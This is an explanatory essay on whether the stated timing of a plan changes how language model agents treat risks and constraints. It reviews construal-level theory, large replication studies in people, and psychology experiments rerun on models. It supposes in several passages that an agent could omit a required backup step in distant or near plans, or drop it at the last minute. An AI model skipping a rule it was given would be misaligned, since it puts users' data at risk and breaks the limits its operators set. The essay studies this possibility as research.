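# Does the stated timing of a plan change how language model agents weigh risks and constraints?

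## What construal-level theory predicts about near and distant plans

Construal-level theory, from social psychology, holds that people think of a distant event in general terms, by its purpose and main features, and of a near one in detail. For example, someone who agrees in January to give a talk in October thinks about the topic at first and about train times and slides by late September. Psychologists have used the theory to explain why people take on too much, and why they regret commitments as the date approaches that seemed attractive a year earlier.

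A similar question arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous quantities of human writing. An agent is a language model that plans and acts over several steps, using tools to do things like run commands or edit files. People give an agent a goal, usually some constraints, which are rules or limits it has to respect while pursuing the goal, and often a date. If the date alone changes how much weight an agent gives to a risk, or whether it follows a rule, then an instruction that works in one prompt may fail in another that differs only by the words "next year". No published experiment seems to have varied only the start date of an agent's plan and counted the broken constraints, so the answer has to come from related evidence, which can be compared with the predictions of construal-level theory.

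### From distance to choice

Psychological distance is how removed an event seems from the person thinking about it. In *Temporal Construal* (2003), the psychologists Trope and Liberman worked out the theory for distance in time. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) states the theory more generally and lists four kinds of distance: time, space, social closeness, and likelihood.

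A construal is a mental representation of something, and its level is how abstract it is. A high-level construal keeps the few features that give an event its meaning, while a low-level construal also includes context and incidental details. Roughly, a feature is high-level if changing it would substantially change what the event means. For actions, a high-level construal describes why someone does something and a low-level construal describes how. Locking a door is "securing the house" at the high level and "putting a key in the lock" at the low level. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the shift between levels with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

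Abstraction also discards detail. *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal* (Liberman, Sagristano and Trope, 2002) illustrates this with "waving the hand", which could be a greeting or a threat. Anyone who describes it more abstractly has to pick one reading. If they pick "showing friendliness", the description no longer mentions the hand. If the wave was a little too fast for a friendly one, that detail also disappears or gets distorted to fit. This is the most relevant part of the theory for a plan that contains a safety step, because a summary can lose the step without anyone having decided against it.

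Distance therefore affects behaviour in two steps. It first makes thought more abstract (what Calderon and colleagues call the direct effect), and more abstract thought then changes predictions, evaluations and choices (the downstream effects). Each step needs its own evidence. The first is in some doubt in people, because the same researchers, working across 78 laboratories, found an effect of time about a tenth the size of the original one.

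For choice, the claim of Trope and Liberman fits in one line. Let *H* be the value of an option under its high-level description, *L* its value under the low-level description, and *w*(*t*) a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the distance *t*. Then the attractiveness of the option is roughly

*V*(*t*) = *w*(*t*) · *H* + (1 − *w*(*t*)) · *L*.

As *t* grows, *V* moves towards *H*, so the option gets more attractive with distance if *H* is greater than *L* and less attractive if *H* is smaller. For example, giving a dollar to a homeless person late at night in the New York subway sounds better when it is described only as "helping another person", so people should like the idea more for next year than for tonight. Ordinary discounting cannot explain this increase, because it assumes that outcomes lose value when they are delayed.

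Desirability, a high-level feature of an action, is how good its end is. Feasibility, a low-level feature, is how easy the action is to carry out. The theory therefore predicts that people will choose distant projects by desirability and near ones by feasibility.

### A database migration, tomorrow or in a year

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The only rule is that the agent must first make a backup, restore it and check it, so that a failed migration doesn't destroy anything. Two versions of the prompt are identical except that the migration happens tomorrow in one and in a year in the other.

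Even in so plain a case, "timing" can mean several things.

| Term | Meaning | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Start delay | How far in the future a plan begins, according to the prompt | Tomorrow, or in a year |
| Outcome delay | How long after a decision its benefit or harm arrives, according to the prompt | Missing records come to light that evening, or at an audit three years on |
| Deadline | The moment by which the work is due | The new database has to be live by six o'clock |
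| Run length | How many steps the agent takes, or how long it works | Forty commands, or four thousand |

Start delay, outcome delay and deadline normally come from what the prompt says about when things happen, regardless of how much time actually passes. Run length is how long the agent works, and it doesn't depend on a stated date. For example, an agent can write a plan for next year's migration in ten seconds, or spend two days on a migration that starts immediately.

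A finding about start delay may not apply to deadlines, because the two affect a plan in different ways. In one experiment that Trope and Liberman describe, students chose two course assignments at a single sitting, one to begin immediately and one to begin nine weeks later. They had a week to complete either, so the working time was the same for both. Everyday prompts often combine start dates with time pressure. "The migration is tomorrow" gives a start date and also suggests that there is little time. These can have opposite effects, because a near start should draw attention to practical steps such as the backup, while a near deadline makes a three-hour backup hard or impossible to fit in. If agents skip the backup when the job is tomorrow, the reason may simply be that they were short of time.

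Outcome delay raises the separate issue of discounting, and Trope and Liberman suggest that it may also interact with start delay. They argue that the wait for a payment is secondary to its size, so the wait should matter more in a near decision than in a distant one. Long runs cause other problems, because over thousands of steps mistakes accumulate and the backup rule ends up far behind the text the agent is currently working on. These problems would arise whether the prompt scheduled the migration for this week or for the next decade.

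### Is the backup a detail or a principle?

The theory predicts opposite effects of the extra year on the backup rule, depending on whether the rule concerns why the plan is carried out or how it is carried out.

On one reading, the backup is a practical detail, part of how the migration is done. The aim is to get the records into a better system, and if everything goes well the backup contributes nothing to that aim. Its value therefore sits in *L* in the formula above, and because the weight on *L* shrinks with distance, distance weakens the rule. An agent planning for next year would tend to write something like "migrate the records safely to the new platform", where "safely" stands in for the backup. An agent planning for tomorrow would list the copy, the test restore and the check as separate steps.

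On the other reading, the backup follows from a moral principle that one should not risk other people's data. Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, argue that people apply moral principles more readily to distant acts than to near ones, because they see the particular circumstances of near acts, which soften the judgment. *Morality and psychological distance* extends the same reasoning to planning: values and moral rules are abstract and general, so people rely on them more when the situation is far away. Someone planning tomorrow's migration might skip the backup because the disk is nearly full, the copy would run until three in the morning, and last week's backup is probably good enough. These reasons carry little weight for a migration next year, so on this reading people would hold to the rule more firmly when the migration is further away.

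The second result could also arise without any moral principle. Taking the backup is inconvenient, and inconvenience is a matter of feasibility. If feasibility counts for less at a distance, an agent planning a distant migration will readily commit to the backup, a rehearsal and a staged switch-over as well. Trope and Liberman treat limits on time in the same way. People planning a week a year from now consider each activity on its own and overlook that time spent on one is unavailable for the others. Applied to the agent, this predicts a distant plan that looks more careful but does not fit into the four hours of downtime available. An evaluator who scored only the text of the plan would conclude that distance had strengthened the constraint, but during the migration the agent might drop the backup at the last minute because there was not enough time for it.

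The reason given for the rule could also matter. Mårtensson (2017), in *Construal Level Theory and Moral Judgments*, reviews the human studies, including one in which abstract thinking made people value avoiding harm and being fair more, and loyalty, authority and purity less. If something similar held for agents, they should give a backup rule more weight in distant plans when it is justified by the harm that lost records would do to customers, and less weight when it is justified by "the operations manual requires it". Another study in the review found that abstract thinkers were more willing to be dishonest when it brought in larger donations to charity. So an agent may set aside even a principle if the prompt includes a grander one, for instance that the new database will shorten hospital waiting times.

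This flexibility weakens the theory as a source of predictions. *Explaining the Complex Effect of Construal Level on Moral and Political Attitudes*, a review article, covers some findings that abstraction sharpens moral judgment and others that it does the opposite. It tries to reconcile them by differences in people's core values, in whether they reason from consequences or from duties, and in the methods used to induce abstraction. Those explanations may well be right, but if the backup can be classed as a detail when agents drop it and as a principle when they keep it, the theory predicts neither result. To test the theory, an experimenter would have to establish how the model classifies the rule before varying the date, say by asking whether the backup belongs to the purpose of the job or to the means.

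### Payoffs, probabilities and reasons against

The theory also predicts that people give more weight to the prize and less to the odds when a gamble is further in the future. In the standard account of rational choice, a gamble's value is the probability of winning multiplied by the prize, so the two count equally. A 90% chance of $8.89 and a 10% chance of $80 are both worth about $8. Trope and Liberman argue that people care about the prize whatever the odds, but care about the odds mainly when the prize is worth having. That makes the prize a high-level feature and the probability a low-level one. People should therefore lean towards the likely $8.89 if the gamble is played today and towards the unlikely $80 if it is played in two months.

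If the theory applies to agents, an agent planning the migration a year ahead should think more about what the new database will do for the company and less about how likely the migration is to succeed. The theory also predicts a change in how reasons for and against an activity are weighed. Benefits are often the goal of an activity, while drawbacks are often incidental, like having to wait in line to see a film. In such cases, the further away the activity is, the more the reasons for it should outweigh the reasons against it, which would make distant plans bolder.

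However, these claims can lead to opposite predictions about rare disasters. Suppose the migration has a 2% chance of corrupting the records beyond repair. If distance gives more weight to the size of an outcome and less to its probability, this risk should matter more when the migration is planned for next year, because the loss is enormous and its low probability counts for less. If the loss is instead one of the incidental drawbacks, it should matter less. The gambles used to support the claim about probabilities offered chances of winning and no chance of ruin, so they don't show how distance changes the weight of a small risk of a large loss. Most of the constraints that people place on agents are meant to guard against that kind of risk.

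It also matters whether the agent changes its estimate of a risk or only the weight it gives that estimate. Trope and Liberman contrast their view with future optimism, the tendency to expect better results from distant events. An optimist thinks the distant migration is less likely to fail, whereas a planner who underweights feasibility can estimate a 2% risk for both dates and still skip the backup for the later one. Asking the agent for its estimate would help distinguish the two, but not perfectly, because the theory also allows for overconfident forecasts. People picture distant events without the details that would normally make them less confident, such as a slow network or an unfamiliar file format.

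### When the date ought to matter

Not every difference between the two plans is a bias, because a good engineer would also write different plans for tomorrow and for next year.

Part of the reason is that someone will usually review a distant plan again before carrying it out. Let *q* be the chance that the migration fails in a way only a backup could repair, *L* the loss if it does, and *r* the chance that someone notices a missing backup step before the migration. The expected loss from leaving the step out of the plan is (1 − *r*) · *q* · *L*. With invented figures of 2% for *q* and $500,000 for *L*, the expected loss is $9,000 for a plan for tomorrow with a 10% chance of correction, and $1,000 for a plan for next year with a 90% chance. If working out the backup procedure in detail costs $2,000 in staff time, it is worth doing now for tomorrow's migration and worth postponing for next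 year's.

Distant plans are also more uncertain. In a year the company may have changed its database software or cancelled the project, making a page of exact commands useless. Timing can also change whether an action is worth taking. A backup taken this afternoon protects tomorrow's migration but is nearly useless for one a year away, because it would lack a year of new records. An agent that declines to take it today for the later migration has not broken the rule. Someone planning a year ahead is also more often able to reverse a choice easily, and so has less need to get it right at the first attempt.

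Trope and Liberman trace the habit of thinking abstractly about distant events to these same facts. Details of future events usually arrive late, and people can usually put off deciding, so it makes sense to begin with the broad outline. They also speculate that the habit arose because people come to associate distance with abstraction and then overgeneralise, so they still think abstractly about distant events even when they have the same information about near and distant events and the decision is final in both cases. Under those conditions, the difference in timing no longer justifies thinking more abstractly.

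An agent can be tested fairly under the same conditions. The prompt should state that the script it writes now will run automatically on the given date, that nobody will review or change it, and that the software, the amount of downtime and the storage will be the same. The chance of correction *r* is then zero and the expected loss from omitting the backup is $10,000 for both dates. An agent that includes the backup in tomorrow's script but omits it from next year's has made an error. Including it only in next year's script is harder to judge, because a year leaves more time for something unforeseen to go wrong despite the prompt's assurances, so some extra caution about the distant migration may be sensible.

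The near plan can also be the flawed one. According to the theory, people neglect practical details when they think about the distant future and neglect their larger purposes when they think about the near future. If an agent leaves a backup out of a plan for tomorrow because copying is tedious, but includes it in the same plan for next year because the records matter, comparing the two plans reveals a fault in the near one.

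### Why a model might share the pattern, and why it might not

The most direct reason to expect this pattern in language models is that it exists in the text they learn from. Bhatia and Walasek (2016), in *Event construal and temporal distance in natural language*, looked for it outside the laboratory, in text people had written for their own purposes. According to Penn Today's *Distance to an event changes how people describe it, Penn research shows*, they found that people describe distant events more abstractly and become more specific as the events approach. Language models learn by predicting text, and this regularity helps with prediction. For example, "next year we will" is likely to be followed by a broad aim, and "tomorrow morning we will" by a time and a place.

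However, the training text doesn't record why its writers were vague. Many were justifiably vague about next year because they didn't know the details. A model could learn to associate far dates with general language and then apply that association to a prompt that supplies every detail. This would closely resemble the overgeneralising that Trope and Liberman attribute to people, though it would arise in a different way. The experimental method also carries over with almost no change, because a prompt can use the same wording that participants read. Liberman and colleagues report that experimenters made an activity seem distant by adding "sometime next year" to its description, where other participants read "tomorrow".

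However, *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* defines distance relative to the self in the here and now, and a language model has no obvious equivalent. It may have no reliable information about today's date unless the prompt contains it, and it does not live through the approach of an event, when details such as hotel bookings and train times come up as the day gets closer. If people acquire the habit of thinking differently about near and distant events through that experience, a model can only acquire it second-hand, if at all. Developers also train models further to follow instructions, and a model that has learned to obey an explicit rule may obey it whatever the plan's date.

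Even a model that had fully learned the pattern might show it only in its wording. It could write "ensure data integrity" for next year and "copy the records to the second server and test the copy" for tomorrow, but run the same commands in both cases. Trope and Liberman note that people can counteract the abstraction that comes with distance by practising a far-off task or planning it in full detail, as they do with practice talks and simulated interviews. An agent that operates a database has to do something like this every time, because it must eventually write out exact commands. If the theory applies to agents at all, the date should have the largest effect when they write outlines or approve other people's plans, and a smaller effect when the prompt asks for the complete script.

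## How well the theory holds up in people

If language models treat distant plans differently from near ones, they probably learned this from human writing, so it matters how strong the pattern is in people. Early experiments found large differences between the choices people made for now and for later. Psychologists proposed that people think more abstractly about the distant future, but much larger experiments have since found that a distant date barely makes people think more abstractly.

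### Choosing for now and for later

Liberman and Trope published the best-known choice experiments in 1998 and described them in a later review. In one, students at Tel Aviv University made a real choice between assignments for a course they were taking. The readings were either in Hebrew, their native language, or in English, which was harder for them. The topic was either interesting (romantic love, for example) or dull (the history of social psychology). Students were willing to accept a dull topic in exchange for easy readings when the assignment began immediately, but were willing to struggle with English for an interesting topic when it was nine weeks away.

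The students had the same working time for both assignments, but they knew what else they had to do in the coming week and probably knew much less about a week two months away. They could also expect English readings in social psychology to get easier after nine more weeks of the course. Part of the shift may therefore have been a sensible response to these differences.

Another experiment concerned a hard limit, the number of hours in a week. Participants planned how long they would spend on studying, classes, television, paid work and similar activities. One group planned the following week and the other planned a week one year later, with about 65 people in each group. The near plans added up to 67.5 hours on average and the distant ones to 81.5. People who planned more academic work for the following week tended to plan less time for everything else (a correlation of −0.42), but in the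 distant plans the two were almost unrelated (0.09). The distant planners seem to have overlooked that the activities compete for time, although 81.5 hours still fits into a week.

Trope and Liberman also tested features that are useful but secondary to a person's goal. They offered people a radio with good sound and a poor built-in clock, or one with poor sound and a good clock. The preference for good sound was stronger when the choice concerned the distant future. In a similar experiment with short films, placing the choice in the distant future strengthened the preference for the informative film among people who wanted to learn something, and for the funny film among people who wanted cheering up. If agents behaved the same way, a rule written into the goal ("move the records without putting any at risk") would gain weight in a distant plan, while the same rule listed afterwards as an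 extra requirement would lose weight.

An unwelcome check on one's own work can also be a constraint. Freitas, Salovey and Liberman (2001) found that people preferred accurate but unflattering feedback when they would get it in the distant future, and flattering but uninformative feedback when they would get it soon. By analogy, people would more readily agree to an audit next year than to one this afternoon.

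### Odds, prizes and reasons against

Sagristano, Trope and Liberman (2002) tested the prediction about gambles by asking people to bid for 20 of them, to be played either that day or two months later. The chance of winning ranged from 10% to 90%, and each gamble had an expected value of $4, $6, $8 or $10. People bid the most for likely small prizes when the gambles were that day, but for unlikely large prizes when they were two months away. The reasons people gave also shifted with the delay, from the odds to the prize.

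Other researchers' findings support this result. *Temporal Distance Reduces the Attractiveness of P-bets Compared to $-bets* extends it to real choices with substantial amounts of money. A P-bet offers a likely small prize, and a $-bet offers an unlikely large one. Noussair and Wu (2006) and Abdellaoui and colleagues (2011) had also reported that people are less cautious when a gamble will be settled later.

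The explanation is less certain, because delaying a gamble by two months also delayed its payout by two months, and people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. Suppose a two-month wait takes 20% off the value of $8.89 but only 10% off the value of $80. A 90% chance of the small prize is then worth 0.9 × $7.11 = $6.40, and a 10% chance of the large one is worth 0.1 × $72 = $7.20. The riskier gamble is worth more without any change in how abstractly people think. Trope and Liberman object that this kind of discounting can't easily explain a full reversal, since the larger prize should then count for more at both dates. But ordinary risk aversion could make people prefer the safer gamble today, and the difference in discounting could reverse that preference for a later date.

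None of this shows that people stop worrying about distant bad outcomes. When Liberman and colleagues asked people to list the events of a good or bad day, either tomorrow or a year away, the good days were better and the bad days worse when they were a year away. If the same holds for disasters, a distant one might look more serious than a near one.

In *The Pros and Cons of Temporally Near and Distant Action* (2004), Eyal and colleagues found that people consider the reasons against an action only if the reasons for it are good enough, but consider the reasons for it regardless of the drawbacks. They concluded that the reasons for an action are higher-level than the reasons against it, which leads to the prediction that distant plans will be bolder. The asymmetry is milder than it may sound, because people skip the drawbacks mainly for plans they would reject anyway.

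### Judging distant wrongs

The moral experiments bear most directly on whether a distant date strengthens a rule. In one of four studies by Eyal and colleagues, all conducted in Israel, participants read about a woman who cuts up an old national flag for cleaning rags, a family that considers eating its dog after a car has killed it, and a case of incest. They judged the acts more harshly when they imagined them happening in a year rather than tomorrow. In another study, people thought more highly of good deeds, such as adopting a disabled child, when the deeds were distant. According to *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences*, participants also tended to describe the distant flag-cutting as desecrating a national symbol and the near one as cutting a flag into rags. This fits the idea that people notice the principle more when an act is further in the future.

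Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, tried to build on these findings but got the opposite result. In their first experiment, 34 students at Northwestern University answered a chain of questions about improving their health. Half answered "why?" repeatedly, which leads to more abstract thinking, and half answered "how?", which leads to more concrete thinking. All then rated the severity of four wrongs on an 11-point scale. The concrete thinkers gave harsher ratings, averaging 3.67 against 2.55. Three more experiments, with 32 to 46 students each, had results in the same direction, and in one of them concrete thinkers also gave more credit for good deeds.

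Gong and Medin then repeated the tomorrow-or-next-year study exactly, with 36 students, and again found harsher judgments of the near acts. Eyal supplied the original materials and ran two of their experiments with Israeli participants. One produced a result in the same direction as Gong and Medin's, but it was not statistically significant, and the other showed little effect. All of these samples were small. Žeželj and Jokić (2014) ran four larger studies to settle the disagreement, and report in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* that distance in time had no systematic effect.

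Either direction has a plausible explanation. Gong and Medin suggest that concrete details make a wrong more vivid and so more upsetting. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* gives an evolutionary argument for the same direction: condemning someone is risky, and the benefits, such as deterring attacks on oneself, come mostly from condemning wrongs close at hand. Because the theories conflict and the larger studies found no systematic effect, the human evidence gives no good reason to expect an agent to hold a moral rule more or less firmly because a plan is a year away.

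The participants were also judging other people's behaviour, and none of them had to follow a rule when doing so put them at a disadvantage. Their task was more like an agent reviewing someone else's migration plan than an agent deciding whether to skip its own backup.

### Does distance make people think abstractly?

Liberman and Trope first tested this with 32 participants, using the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. It lists everyday activities, such as locking a door, each with a concrete and an abstract description. Participants imagined doing 19 of these activities either tomorrow or next year and picked the description they preferred. Their score was the number of abstract descriptions they chose.

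People who imagined next year scored higher on average than those who imagined tomorrow, by 0.92 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the next-year group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the tomorrow group about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Soderberg and colleagues (2015) combined 310 results from 125 studies of distance and abstraction. Their average effect for distance in time was about 0.49, according to Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (2021). Such an average is too high if researchers published their successes but not their failures. Calderon and colleagues report that Maier and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data with a method that corrects for this and estimated an effect of distance on abstraction close to zero. Maier and colleagues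 also found far more positive results than studies of that size should produce. If each study has an even chance of detecting a real effect, about half should fail to detect it, so a literature made up almost entirely of successes must be missing some failures.

Ledgerwood, who had worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, then tested the effect with Sánchez and colleagues in an experiment whose analysis they registered in advance. To make the distance feel real, they had students select the date one day or one year ahead and spend a minute imagining their lives then before filling in the form. Among 485 participants, the average score was 13.88 out of 25 for the distant date and 12.60 for the near one, a *d* of 0.28. For example, 70% chose "securing the house" for next year and 65% for tomorrow. This is good evidence for a real effect, though one less than a third as large as in the original experiment.

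Sánchez and colleagues also list earlier experiments that used the same form, including those of Kane and colleagues (2012), a dissertation by Darwent (2012) and unpublished data from Bar-Anan (2009). The table below shows the earlier experiments that used a future date and the two newest experiments. A positive number means more abstract answers for the distant date. The figures for Kane, Darwent and Bar-Anan are Hedges's *g*, which is nearly identical to Cohen's *d*.

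| Experiment | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liberman and Trope (1998) | 32 | 0.92 |
| Kane and colleagues (2012) | about 38 | 0.32 |
| Darwent (2012) | 150 | 0.34 |
| Sánchez and colleagues | 485 | 0.28 |
| Bar-Anan (2009) | 897 | −0.18 |
| Calderon and colleagues | 2,941 | 0.08 |

### The test in 78 laboratories

The experiment in the last row is part of a much larger project by Calderon and colleagues, who collected data from 11,775 people, mostly young adults, in 27 countries and regions. It was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before anyone collected the data. Each participant took one of four tests, on distance in time, distance in space, social distance or likelihood. The test on time used the original study's materials, with the same 19 activities.

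People who imagined next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions on average, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. The difference is a *d* of 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.16. A randomly chosen person from the distant group would outscore one from the near group about 52% of the time. Distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55 in the original experiment, and likelihood had an effect of 0.03. The confidence intervals for both effects included zero.

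The participants did feel the difference in timing, since on a separate question they rated next year as much more distant than tomorrow (*d* = 0.98). The form can also detect abstract thinking. In an earlier test, when the researchers directly told people to think abstractly or concretely, scores differed by 1.42 standard deviations. Results varied between laboratories no more than chance would produce, so the average did not hide a strong effect in some places and none in others. The meta-analysis had found much larger effects in the laboratory than online, but here the two settings gave similar results.

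Even the small effect of time is fragile. About a fifth of the participants in that test later gave the wrong answer when asked which date they had imagined. Excluding them left the estimate at 0.08 but widened the interval to include zero. Of the 19 activities, five showed a clear effect in the predicted direction and five in the opposite direction.

Another problem with the form is that its abstract descriptions tend to be more pleasant. For resisting temptation, "showing moral courage" is more flattering than "saying no". In a pretest, people rated the abstract descriptions as more positive by 0.75 standard deviations. This mattered most for social distance, where people described the actions of someone similar to themselves more abstractly than those of a stranger, the opposite of what the theory predicts (*d* = −0.27). That effect vanished once the researchers controlled for pleasantness.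 For time, the same correction raised the estimate slightly, to 0.12, so pleasantness doesn't account for the small effect of time. It could still distort results when the form is given to a language model, because a model that merely tends to choose positive wording would appear to think abstractly.

### Why small experiments found a large effect

The number of people needed in each group, *n*, depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly

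*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For *d* = 0.92, the formula gives about 19 people per group. For *d* = 0.08, it gives about 2,450 per group, or 4,900 in total, close to the 4,927 that Calderon and colleagues calculate. An effect a little over a twelfth of the size needs about 130 times as many people, because the formula divides by *d* squared.

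The typical earlier experiment on distance and abstraction had 70 participants, which gave it about a one in twenty chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 standard deviations. Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. If the original 32 participants were split evenly into two groups, a difference had to be at least 0.72 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true effect is 0.08, every significant result from an experiment of that size overstates it at least ninefold or gets the direction wrong.

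### What a defender of the theory can answer

One answer is that the large study used a weak manipulation. Sánchez and colleagues had argued for a stronger one, with a longer gap between the two dates and a near date some weeks away, because the meta-analysis suggested that tomorrow and next year may not be the best pair to compare. They found a larger effect with their own, more engaging procedure. The two results are also compatible, because both confidence intervals include values between about 0.10 and 0.16. Calderon and colleagues, however, found no sign that the effect was larger in laboratories where the dates felt further apart.

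This answer is of limited help for language models, because a date in a prompt is usually just a phrase, like the "next year" in the large study. Few people who give an agent a task ask it to spend a minute imagining its life a year from now.

The other answer is that the Behavior Identification Form covers only the difference between why and how, whereas the theory also predicts, for example, that people sort distant things into broader categories. Calderon and colleagues accept this limitation, and mention work by Nguyen and colleagues (2023) suggesting that a modified form may give larger and more reliable effects of time. Calderon's team had also tried to use other measures, but of the five they tested on computers, only this form responded properly when people were told to think abstractly. So the theory may still be right about kinds of abstraction that the form misses, but its defenders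 need a measure that captures them.

### Choices may change without abstraction

The large study tested only whether distance makes people think more abstractly. It did not test choices between easy and interesting assignments, plans for a busy week, or bids on gambles. FORRT's *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one replication of Liberman and Trope's 1998 paper, by Calderon and colleagues, and marks it as failed. That replication repeated only the questionnaire, so the atlas lists no attempt to repeat the assignment experiment.

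The small effect on abstraction casts doubt on the explanation for these choices. If distance raises abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of abstraction changes a choice by *b* standard deviations, then abstraction accounts for a change of 0.08 × *b*. Even if *b* were 1, a very strong influence, the change would be only 0.08. Soderberg and colleagues estimated medium-sized effects on choices and judgments, which by convention means around 0.5. Noise in the questionnaire can't explain the difference, because even if half the variation in scores were noise, the corrected effect on abstraction would be only about 0.11.

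Either the effects on choice are much smaller than the published ones, or most of the change comes about in some other way. Failed studies may be missing from the literature on choices, as they are from the literature on abstraction, and Calderon and colleagues describe the few independent replications, most of which concern such later effects, as mixed. But people could also choose differently for next year because they know how busy they are this week, because the thought of losing money is less frightening when the gamble is months away, or because they discount large prizes less steeply than small ones.

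A language model could likewise have learned from human writing that people accept harder tasks and lower chances of success when a plan is for a later date, without learning to describe those tasks more abstractly. A test of agents therefore has to record which options they choose and which rules they break, because the wording of a plan may be a poor guide to either.

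## Human psychology experiments rerun on language models

Researchers can test whether language models share a human pattern by giving them the experiment that revealed it in people. They put the text that participants read into a prompt, ask for an answer in the same format, repeat this many times for each condition, and run the original statistical test on the answers. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) described an early version of this method and tested it partly on newly written material, including an obedience scenario similar to Stanley Milgram's electric-shock experiment.

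The questionnaire that Calderon and colleagues gave to thousands of people would need almost no adaptation for language models. A model could choose descriptions for the same 19 activities, with "tomorrow" in half the prompts and "next year" in the other half. No published study seems to have done this, or to have given a model the near and distant versions of any other construal experiment. The nearest work concerns the perception of time and doesn't test whether distance leads to abstraction. *The Other Mind* (2025) found that models judge the distance between years much as people judge loudness or brightness, with equal steps seeming smaller further from a reference point. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) examines human illusions about how quickly time passes in a story, using recent models such as GPT-5.5.

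Anyone who runs the missing experiment will need to be careful with effect sizes. The simulated participants all come from one model, so their answers differ only because of randomness in text generation or because the researcher adds an invented personality to each prompt. Their answers usually vary much less than people's, so the same difference between two averages produces a larger Cohen's *d*, which divides that difference by the standard deviation. In the study across 78 laboratories, people chose 0.32 more abstract descriptions for next year, and their scores had a standard deviation of about 4, so *d* was 0.08. If a model's scores differed by the same 0.32 but had a standard deviation of 0.4, *d* would be 0.8, nearly as large as in Liberman and Trope's original experiment.

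In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when they repeated 14 human studies on four models. At the two lowest settings for randomness, 12 effects were larger than 4 standard deviations, and one reached 21.6. In the project they were repeating, no human result exceeded 2. The difference in raw scores is therefore a better measure than *d* for models.

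### "Why" and "how" prompts

Yoo and Lee (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-Like Abstract Thinking Patterns*, came closest to running a construal experiment on a model. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta that is now several generations old. They set the construal level directly, rather than by varying a date, using prompts adapted from instructions that psychologists had used on people. The abstract prompts told the model to focus on why it was doing a task, and the concrete ones on how to carry it out. They wrote five paragraph-long prompts and five single-sentence prompts of each kind.

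The model then wrote short essays on 136 topics from the GRE, an American exam for graduate admissions. One topic was whether teachers should consider students' interests when planning courses. A program trained on human-labelled texts scored each essay for concreteness from 0 to 5. Yoo and Lee also adjusted for the concreteness of the prompts, which could otherwise have carried over into the essays.

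The essays were more abstract after "why" prompts, but only two of the four comparisons were statistically significant. The last column below gives the results in standard deviations, using *d* ≈ 2 × √(*F*/269) for two groups of equal size.

| Prompts | Model size | *F*(1, 269) | *p* | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 7 billion | 0.75 | 0.386 | 0.11 |
| Paragraphs | 13 billion | 6.03 | 0.015 | 0.30 |
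| Sentences | 7 billion | 4.87 | 0.028 | 0.27 |
| Sentences | 13 billion | 1.78 | 0.183 | 0.16 |

Yoo and Lee suggest that the larger model made better use of detailed instructions, while the smaller model made better use of short ones. That is possible, but chance could also explain the pattern. The simplest correction for running four tests lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0125, and none of the four results meets it.

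The differences were also small in practice. Two of the essays on course planning scored 2.45 (after a "why" prompt) and 2.63 (after a "how" prompt). Both begin by strongly agreeing with the statement, but the first then discusses the ultimate purpose of education, while the second gives a numbered list of reasons. The prompt changed the presentation more than the opinion.

In a further test, Yoo and Lee expected concrete prompts to help the model identify the emotion in a text, and abstract prompts to help it judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy rose by 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points on the emotion task and by 1.8 and 0.3 points on the reasoning task. All four changes were in the predicted direction, but Yoo and Lee reported no significance tests for them.

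This leaves the link from distance to abstraction untested in models. In people, a direct instruction to think abstractly had an effect of 1.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 for a distant date. A direct instruction shifted Llama 2's essays by at most 0.30, so if the same ratio held, a distant date would shift them by about 0.02. This estimate is rough because the human figures come from a questionnaire and the model's from essays, but it gives no reason to expect a large effect.

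### How often models reproduce published effects

Much larger projects have covered other parts of psychology. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Each model reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects, and the effects were typically two to three times as large as in people. An earlier project, *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024), tried 14 studies on GPT-3.5. Only eight could be analysed, partly because the model sometimes gave the same answer every time, and three of those reproduced the original result.

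Cui and colleagues reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. This rate is more relevant to stated timing because most of what construal-level theory predicts about choice is an interaction. In Liberman and Trope's assignment experiment, for example, the delay changed how much students cared about an interesting topic compared with an easy text.

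Their models also produced significant effects in 68% to 83% of the cases where the human study had found none, so a significant result was about as likely when people had shown no effect as when they had shown one. Some of the human studies may have missed small effects, and Cui and colleagues point out that models give less noisy data. Even so, a significant difference between "tomorrow" and "next year" in a model would be weak evidence of one in people. It would still matter for agents, because a large enough difference can change what a model does even if people don't show it.

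*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated nine experiments from operations management on 11 models. Larger and newer models generally did better. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 reproduced seven of the nine experiments, and the 7-billion-parameter version reproduced three. The experiment that models most often failed to reproduce was about how waiting time affects what people buy.

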